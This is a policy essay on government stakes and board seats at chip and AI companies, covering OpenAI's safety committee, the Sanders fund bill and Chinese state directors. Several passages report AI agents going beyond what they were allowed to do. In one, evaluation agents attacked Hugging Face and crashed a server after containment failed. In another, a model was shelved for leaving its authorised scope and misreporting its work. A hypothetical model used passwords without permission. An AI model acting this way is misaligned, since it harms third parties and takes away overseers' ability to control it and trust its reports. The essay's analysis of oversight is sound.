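Export rules also gave the government a say over Nvidia's business. Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from one chip in China for permission to export it, and later 25% for a more advanced one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. According to the same article, the White House cut the AI company Anthropic off from government work after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI model for mass domestic surveillance or to control weapons.

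Such pressure works better on companies that need more from the government. The Cato Institute, citing Bloomberg, says Trilogy Metals gave up a stake in exchange for approval of a road to its Alaskan mine. Pure Lithium, a battery start-up, was in a better position to refuse. In July 2026 Lutnick demanded 51% of the company and offered to arrange money for a factory that Pure Lithium would operate but not own. The company offered 9.9% and rejected the deal when the department insisted on 51%.

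### The case for staying passive

Supporters of passive stakes can argue that a government that regulates an industry should not also run one of the companies in it, a conflict the AIG trust was designed to avoid. A passive stake may also reassure foreign customers, who provided 76% of Intel's revenue in 2024 and might not want to buy chips from a company directed by the US government.

Passive shares also let taxpayers benefit if a subsidised company recovers. Jonathan Hillman, who runs CFR's tracker, told Patterson and Mallaby that without such a share, taxpayers bear mainly the losses. The government's Intel shares peaked at $61.7 billion in June 2026 and were worth $27.1 billion at the start of December, still more than three times the grants it exchanged for them. But these are paper gains, and selling a large block could push the price down.

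One objection to passive ownership is that the owner can influence a company without answering for it. A state-appointed director has legal duties to the company, and board minutes may record what the director argued. Neither safeguard applies when a commerce secretary phones a customer on a company's behalf. More than a year passed before the public learned what Shapiro had told Intel, and it learned only because a shareholder had sued. It learned of the demand to Pure Lithium because Reuters obtained the company's correspondence.

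Oversight of the new holdings is also weak. Congress authorised the bank rescues of 2008 and created a special inspector general and an oversight panel to watch over them, while its auditors reviewed the spending. According to Roytburg, nothing similar covers the new stakes, which at least four agencies hold without a common public register. Only one of the four, the Development Finance Corporation, has clear legal authority to own shares. (The Commerce Department argues that the CHIPS Act lets it enter into the transactions it needs.)

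Trump's own investments create a further conflict. Roytburg reports that accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his children manage his assets in a trust.

This objection is convincing in Intel's case, but a board seat would not answer it. A government with a director could still phone Apple, delay a permit or threaten to withhold a grant, and it would have board papers to help it time these moves. The AIG trust dealt with part of the problem by giving the votes to people who had no other power over the company. Intel's agreement leaves the votes with the department that controls its grants. Intel also warned investors that no other part of the government had promised to support the deal or refrain from challenging it.

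Congress could require officials to publish any request they make to a company in which the government owns shares, as a statute can require a minister to publish directions to a board. Patterson and Mallaby report that a House bill would at least give the executive's investments a legal framework. Democrats, who won control of Congress in the November 2026 elections, have signalled that they want to investigate the stakes, according to CBS News.

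## What board seats have controlled at AI and internet companies

The US government can vote its shares in Intel, but they give it no information from the board. At the AI company OpenAI, even the directors have sometimes known little about an important launch. They have wide formal powers, and in 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, though staff and investors reversed the dismissal within days. A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can stop the company from releasing a model, but it is unclear whether the committee had any part in OpenAI's decisions to pause training and cancel a model in 2026.

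### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, said in 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the release on Twitter. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview, so its executives may not have expected it to matter much. Volkswagen's managers likewise decided that an American recall was too routine for the supervisory board. A state-appointed director at OpenAI would probably not have been told in advance either, unless the company had made releases a reserved matter.

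On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. A nonprofit controlled the company, so investors could not outvote its board. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis endangered. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Three of the four directors who voted against him left the board.

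OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman, but they could not make the staff stay, and an AI company that loses its researchers loses most of its value. A government-appointed director would face the same limit even with the support of most of the board.

The episode is weaker evidence of how a dispute over safety would end. WilmerHale, a law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board, concluded that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between Altman and the directors, not from concerns about product safety. The directors also gave the staff little explanation. Employees might have been less willing to leave if the board had shown them the results of a failed safety test.

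Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI without a board seat, and had almost no warning before the board dismissed Sam Altman. After the crisis it received the right to send an observer without a vote. It gave up the role in July 2024, saying the new board had made enough progress that an observer was no longer needed. At the time, competition authorities in Europe and the United States were examining its ties to OpenAI. There is no public evidence that the observer changed any decision. Microsoft had more influence during the crisis, when it had no observer but could offer jobs to OpenAI's staff.

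### Who controls OpenAI since 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose charter names a public purpose. The law professors Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg write in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that directors of such a company must balance shareholders' interests against the public purpose and the interests of others the company affects. According to them, these directors can justify giving up some profit for safety more easily than directors of an ordinary company, but the law largely leaves the balance to the directors, and courts generally defer to their judgment.

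OpenAI accepted a stricter rule in an agreement with the California Attorney General (2025). On safety and security, its directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. A director could therefore vote to delay a dangerous model without having to show, as a British director normally would, that the delay was good for business.

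The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds about 26% of the company, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). But a special class of shares gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, although the agreement does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or, with some exceptions, create other shares that can vote for directors.

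The Foundation has a financial interest in OpenAI making money. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a compliance review by AI safety advocates who had opposed parts of the restructuring. Eldar and Ørberg argue that the new structure aligns the nonprofit's interests with investors' interests. The Japanese state has a similar conflict of interest at TEPCO. The Foundation's board and the company's board also have nearly the same members, so most Foundation directors oversee a board they sit on.

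### A committee that can stop a release

The Safety and Security Committee began with much less power. When OpenAI (2024) announced it in May 2024, Altman was a member and its task was to make recommendations to the full board. In September 2024 the nonprofit's board gave it authority to oversee safety and security in the development and release of models. The California agreement kept the committee under the nonprofit and preserved its powers after the restructuring. The agreement requires a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, consistent with earlier practice. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a release even if the model has passed OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

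The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may observe all meetings of the company's board and its committees, though he is not a director. He receives everything the directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get. If he learns about a dangerous model at a company board meeting, he can ask his committee to stop it. Observer agreements usually give much narrower access and no power to act on what the observer hears.

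Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter later provided some evidence when he testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. He said that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model, had often caused other delays by asking for more data, and had met no pushback from the company. The testimony was sworn, but Kolter was describing his own committee, and the advocates note that the public does not know when or why it acted. A company may also accept a delay much more readily than a permanent ban.

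OpenAI has not published the contract or explained which decisions count as safety and security, so outsiders cannot tell how far the approval right extends. The committee's members work part-time, and the advocates found no public evidence that they have any oversight staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". That description is hard to reconcile with the committee's job of checking the company's work.

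In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on keeping AI systems under human control, joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the committee, and became a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment appears to fulfil OpenAI's promise to have a second director who serves only the nonprofit. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

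Christiano also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates advanced models, but the government did not appoint him to OpenAI and he does not report to it about the board. His appointment gives OpenAI someone with government experience. In his government job, he will stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations, so the government loses his help in assessing models from OpenAI and its competitors.

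### What two attorneys general obtained without a seat

California and Delaware obtained these commitments without buying shares or appointing a director. Their attorneys general supervise charities, and OpenAI wanted assurance that they would not object to its restructuring. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but OpenAI changed it after both attorneys general intervened, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware spent more than a year on its review and hired independent lawyers and financial advisers.

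The California attorney general also secured ongoing access to information. Senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a move out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a transaction and charge the Foundation for reasonable costs. Delaware receives advance notice of significant governance changes.

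OpenAI's agreement with the attorney general probably did more for safety than a single board seat would have, because it set safety duties for every company director and protected the committee's existing power over releases. But it gives the attorney general no direct right to block a model. If OpenAI breaks its promises, the state has to persuade it to comply or go to court. Quarterly meetings may also come too late, since a company can test and release a model between meetings. Other governments could not easily make the same agreement with an AI company that is not controlled by a charity and needs no such approval.

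### Who decided to pause in 2026

An incident in July 2026 seriously tested the new structure. During a security evaluation, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required", according to the advocates' review. On 4 July, agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later.

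The advocates could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about earlier failures to contain the agents. Its power to halt releases would not have prevented the attack, because the company was still testing the models. The committee also oversees development, but it could have intervened only if it had known that something was wrong. Employees made the important decisions while investigating what may have looked like technical faults.

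After the attack, OpenAI (2026) said it was reviewing the incident "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". SecurityBrief reported that OpenAI also briefed the committee regularly on tighter controls and their effect.

The committee's part in the training pauses is less clear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI restarted a large run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place. Both documents describe the safeguards at length, but neither mentions the committee.

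OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. The committee had the final say over that release, according to *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a user-submitted report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The report does not say how the committee used this power. It also notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent incidents.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed it had dropped the October release of its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. In the explanation quoted in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026), she referred to internal standards and did not mention a committee decision. The company said it would continue training only after improving its safeguards, according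 to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). In October it announced that training had resumed without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

The public record doesn't show whether the committee ordered, requested or approved any of these pauses, or the decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It may have pressed for them in private. Executives may have held the model back because they expected the committee to refuse, or they may have decided without the committee. OpenAI can delay a commercially important model, but these decisions are not evidence that its board structure caused the delay. In WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), Toner called the September pause a good decision and questioned whether companies racing against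 one another would judge the risks as the public would want.

A dispute in October showed how much the committee may depend on employees to learn about risks. After OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni from its safety and alignment staff, they appealed to the committee and two other bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak, and that people who work on safety see risks before anyone else. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found serious breaches of its rules on sensitive information, and denied dismissing them for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Whoever is right, part-time directors will learn less about a dangerous model if researchers think they could lose their jobs for speaking up.

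### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, is also a public benefit corporation, but an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint a majority of its directors. Eldar and Ørberg write that the trust exists to govern the company, not to collect its profits. Its trustees therefore don't have the Foundation's financial reason to favour a release.

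The trust influences releases through the directors it chooses. Those directors still depend on managers for information, and a large enough majority of shareholders can amend the trust and its powers. Eldar and Ørberg think this provision is meant for extreme circumstances. But the trust might matter most in those circumstances, for example if its directors refused to release a model the company needed to survive.

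The professors see Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its AI as a sign that the company's trust structure works. Anthropic did put its restrictions ahead of government business, but its founders and executives may have made the same choice without a trust. Clearer evidence would be a case where the trust's directors overruled the managers on safety and the decision stood.

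### Chinese state directors at internet companies

China has put state-appointed directors on the boards of internet companies through what it calls special management shares. In April 2021 an investment company backed by state bodies, including a fund linked to the country's internet regulator, took 1% of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance. The subsidiary held licences for Chinese services, including the video app Douyin. The investor could appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and chose a government official. ByteDance has said that the arrangement does not affect TikTok, its video app for users outside China.

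A similar investor had bought 1% of a unit of the social network Weibo a year earlier. Weibo told its shareholders that the investor could appoint one of three directors and veto certain decisions about content. Government-appointed directors elsewhere usually lack such a veto. State funds have reportedly taken small stakes in units of other platforms, including Alibaba.

The Chinese state could already control these companies as their regulator, without a board seat. In April 2018, three years before the investment in ByteDance's subsidiary, regulators ordered the company to shut down a popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi. ByteDance's founder apologised publicly, and the company promised to expand its team of content reviewers to 10,000.

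A board seat lets the state intervene earlier and without a public order. An official on the board can learn about a new service before its launch and object while the company can still change it. An official with a veto over content can also decide cases that the rules leave open. But managers know that the same state can withdraw a licence or close an app, so it is hard to tell whether they are following the director or the regulator. A government with a 1% stake and a board seat, but no power to close the service, should expect much less obedience.

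## Proposals for government seats at AI companies

In 2026 OpenAI offered the US government a 5% stake, with no reported board seat. The same year, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own half of every large AI company, with directors who could put public safety ahead of profit.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

OpenAI first approached the White House about a stake more than a year before the talks became public in June 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026). President Trump confirmed the discussions that month and said such a deal "could be a beautiful thing". The Financial Times reported the 5% figure on 2 July. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary. OpenAI wanted other AI companies to give the government similar stakes so that households could share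 in the industry's growth, perhaps through "Trump accounts", government-backed investment accounts for children.

At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion. It would give the government little say over the board, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors through a special class of shares. But as Axios pointed out, the stake would give the government a financial interest in whether to limit a release. If a long delay cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the government would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. That is small relative to the federal budget, but it could matter to politicians who had promised voters a payout.

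An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. Patterson and Mallaby also mention government contracts as a possible motive. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, thought the government should simply tax AI companies. A tax would also give the government an interest in their profits, but would apply equally to competitors and would not make the state a part-owner of companies it regulates.

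The government took its Intel stake under the CHIPS Act, but Axios reported that a deal with the AI companies would probably need a new law. Roytburg reports that Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to Trump, has said the administration's existing stakes are "like a down payment on a sovereign wealth fund".

The talks had produced no announced deal with OpenAI by late November. In an interview with TIME on 28 September, Trump said he would not nationalise the leading AI companies. When asked why the government did not take shares in them, as it had in Intel, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration had both denied discussing a government stake in the company.

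In November Trump told CNBC that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but was concerned about legal issues such as insider trading, according to CBS News. Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’* reported that, a day after Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Trump said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own part of the company. His legal concern was reasonable, since his administration had just lobbied the directors over who should run Nvidia.

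### What the Sanders bill would do

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. It covers companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, computing equipment, advanced AI models or robotics. Each would have to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of the company. A company with 100 shares would create another 100, as American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* explains. If a company later issued more shares, even to its staff, it would have to give the government an equal number. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI business.

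A seven-member commission would manage the shares in a public fund. The president would choose the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commissioners, like the AIG trustees, would therefore have some independence from the officials who regulate the companies.

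The commission would also choose people to represent the fund on each company's board. It would have to use its votes to elect them "in the largest number the Fund's equity interests entitle it to elect". These directors would have to advance five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Pursuing these goals would count as a proper purpose "even where doing so conflicts with the financial interests of the company". This rule would override state corporate law, the company's charter and a public benefit corporation's duty to balance different interests.

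The bill also protects these directors from lawsuits. Neither they nor a board decision made under the clause could be "subject to liability or challenge on the ground that it advanced those goals". A director who wanted to delay a dangerous model could therefore say openly that the delay would protect the public and cost the company money. The American Action Forum, a think tank that opposes the bill, thinks the immunity also covers other directors who agree. The text is less clear on this point, because it protects the board's decision but does not mention the other directors.

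The immunity is very broad because the bill does not rank the goals. If delaying a model would lead to redundancies, one of the fund's directors could vote for delay, citing public safety, and another could vote for release, citing worker welfare, and both would be protected. The clause would therefore make it easier for directors to put safety first, but would not require it.

The commission would have to publish its shareholder votes every quarter and report once a year on the main positions taken in boardrooms, leaving out inside information. The annual reporting requirement appears to contain a drafting error. It refers to "each commissioner serving on the board of directors" of an AI company, but the bill bars anyone on such a board from being a commissioner. Read literally, the requirement might not cover the people who represent the fund.

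Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) called the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats won control in November, but Trump could veto the bill, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it if it did not pass before the new Congress met in January 2027. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) adds that the companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill as unconstitutional.

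### How many directors half the shares would elect

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders promised the government "equal representation" on each board. The bill does not contain that phrase, and the fund's share of board seats would depend on how each company elects its directors.

If a Delaware company elects all nine of its directors at once, the usual rule is that the candidates with the most votes win. If the fund votes for nine candidates and every other shareholder votes for nine rivals, the result is a tie and the existing directors normally stay in office. But ordinary shareholders rarely all vote. If even a few don't, the fund can win all nine seats, and the bill would require it to take them. That would go further than Abdul El-Sayed's proposal for a majority of public directors.

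Under cumulative voting, half the votes would guarantee the fund four of the nine seats. Turnout would decide the last one.

The bill is meant to give the public control, but at OpenAI it could produce deadlock. It requires a company to hand over the same proportion of every class of shares, so the fund would receive half of the special class that appoints OpenAI's directors. The Foundation would hold the other half and would presumably always vote. If the two disagreed, neither could replace a director, and the existing board could stay in place until they compromised or a court intervened.

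### Security directors at defence contractors

Some companies in the United States already have directors with a written duty to protect a public interest. A foreign-owned company that wants to handle American military secrets may have to sign an agreement with the Defense Department that limits its owner's influence. Under the department's industrial security rules, one common type of agreement puts outside directors on the board. The department must approve these directors, who are American citizens with security clearances and no previous ties to the company or its owner. They sit on a permanent board committee that oversees how the company protects classified information and technology subject to export controls.

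These directors have a much narrower task than Sanders's directors would. They take part in ordinary business decisions, but their special duty is to keep secrets from people who should not have them. It is fairly easy to tell whether a director has tried to do that, and much harder to tell whether one has struck the right balance between jobs, competition and the environment.

An AI company could have a similar safety director, approved by the government and responsible for checking that no model leaves the company after failing a specified test. A contractor that breaks its security agreement can lose its clearance and then its classified work. An AI company that earns most of its money from private customers would have less to lose, so the government would need another equally effective penalty, such as a fine or a power to suspend sales.

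### One owner on every rival's board

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, states that the commission would use its voting shares to block decisions that hurt Americans. Sanders argues that the public must be able to slow AI down and a handful of billionaires should not decide its future. Control of a board would have one advantage over regulation, because a board can respond to an unexpected danger using its general authority over the company, whereas a regulator can usually act only under powers that a legislature has already given it.

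The American Action Forum fears that other directors would change their votes to avoid government retaliation. It also expects companies to use their government connection to win contracts or lobby for rules that keep out new competitors. The events at Nvidia suggest that directors can feel this pressure without an official at board meetings, but a seat would let the government see which directors resisted.

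The Forum's main concern is that competition would suffer because the fund would have directors with the same goals at every large AI company. Sending a different person to each company would avoid shared directors, which the Clayton Act bans, but the companies might still coordinate if those people all answered to the same commission. But the Forum overstates the law when it calls common ownership generally illegal. Investment funds routinely own shares in competing companies, and the ban it cites concerns shared directors and officers.

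The bill tries to address this by forbidding the commission to use its votes in a way that "has the effect of coordinating" competitors' conduct. The Forum asks how anyone could enforce that when all the directors must pursue the same goals. The ban could also prevent the fund from coordinating precautions among competitors, which is the most useful thing a common owner could do for safety. Suppose three companies are each about to release a risky model, and each would wait if the others did. An owner of half of each company could arrange for all three to wait, but a court might regard that as illegal coordination. The fund's directors could still press for delay at each company separately, although they might be reluctant to hold one back while its rivals went ahead. Congress could solve this by adding an exception for joint safety measures.

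A common owner would also have a financial interest in the whole industry. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and could begin by paying everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Any safety measure that reduced the companies' value would reduce these payments. The bill would not force the fund to sell shares to make the payments, so the commission might press companies for cash dividends, and a company earns more from a model it sells than from one it holds back. The Japanese state has a similar conflict at TEPCO, but it does not pay every citizen an amount that depends on the reactors.

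OpenAI's plan would have the same problem on a smaller scale if other companies joined it. If they did not join, the government would own part of OpenAI while regulating both it and its competitors. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that a referee with a stake in some of the teams creates "a whole host of problems".

### A vote on a model that failed its test

Suppose a Delaware AI company with nine directors has a model that failed an internal safety test. The model used passwords without permission in three of 100 trials, and the company's limit is one. Managers think a new filter has solved the problem and want to release the model in ten days. The board has delegated release decisions to the chief executive, so the launch will go ahead unless five directors vote to stop it.

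| What the government has | Other directors who must vote to stop the release |
|---|---|
| An observer | Five of nine |
| One director | Four of eight |
| Four directors | One of five |
| Five directors | None |
| A consent right that covers the release | None |

If the launch is ten days away and the next board meeting is five weeks away, a government observer may not hear of the failed test until after the launch, and will usually have no right to call an earlier meeting. A contract requiring the company to report failed tests within two days would give the observer time to act. The observer could then tell the government at once, if the confidentiality clause allowed it, and argue for a delay purely for the public's sake. But the launch would still go ahead unless the directors agreed to delay it or the government had some other power to stop it.

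A single state-appointed director would also learn of the result only if someone reported it, but could then ask to see the test records. The director might not be able to call a board meeting before the launch, because the by-laws may reserve that right for the chair, the chief executive or a minimum number of directors. If the by-laws allowed it, the board could meet by video within a day or two.

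Unless the company was a public benefit corporation, the director would need a business reason for delay, such as the risk of lawsuits after a break-in. The director's vote would decide the matter only if the other eight split four to four. Even then, if government lawyers advised the director to abstain because the state also regulates the company, as happened at the Post Office in 2019, the motion to stop the launch would get four votes and fail.

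With half the shares under Sanders's bill, the fund might have four or five of the nine directors. Its directors would have a much better chance of getting a meeting called, and could openly vote to put public safety first. Five could stop the release and take back the chief executive's authority over future releases by themselves within a few days, while four would need one ally. The staff might still resist, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

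A consent right would let the government act without the board. The agreement could require the government's written approval before the company released any model that had failed an internal safety test. Officials could refuse the same day, on public-interest grounds.

Deciding what the clause covers would be difficult. Managers might claim that the model now passes because of the filter, or that giving it to 1,000 selected customers is a trial, not a release. The agreement would have to define "release" and specify who repeats the test. The government would also need experts who could assess the results in time. If the agreement treated silence as consent after ten days, a short-staffed office could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline. If the company released the model anyway, the government would have to go to court. A court order could make the company switch off its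 own service, but could not recall copies that users had already downloaded.

### What the government did without a seat in 2026

The US government influenced AI releases in 2026 without having a director or observer at any of the leading AI companies. In early July, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios. Sam Altman said the process was not quite "optimal". A week later, he said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with American officials (Fortune, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials*, 2026). In practice, the government had something close to a consent right over those releases without owning any shares. A single government-appointed director could have asked for the same changes, but would have needed at least half of the other directors to agree.

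Axios noted wider concern that controls on release dates were weakening American companies against Chinese competitors. A government that owned part of OpenAI would have had another reason to heed that concern.

The administration also clashed with Anthropic over export controls. Before that dispute, senior officials had discussed taking stakes in major AI companies, according to eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom*. Export controls restrict which foreign people and countries may receive a technology, and they bind a company even if its whole board objects. They are a good way to keep a powerful model from a hostile state, but are less suited to a model that is just as dangerous when American customers use it.

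At the end of September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies signed a voluntary agreement with the White House. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that the agreement covered internal controls, outside audits and security measures. According to the Associated Press, it also provides for a board committee. Such a committee could do more than a lone state-appointed director if it received test results directly and could halt a release, as OpenAI's safety committee already could. The outside auditor could give the committee a source of information besides the managers. But the agreement is not legally enforceable, so a company could overrule its committee without breaking the law.

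Trump has threatened tougher action against companies whose AI agents break into government systems. He told TIME they could face penalties "that are not going to be acceptable to them", while repeating his opposition to AI regulation, Stan reports. The threat gives companies a reason to protect government systems, but it does not cover what they should do when a model fails a safety test before release.
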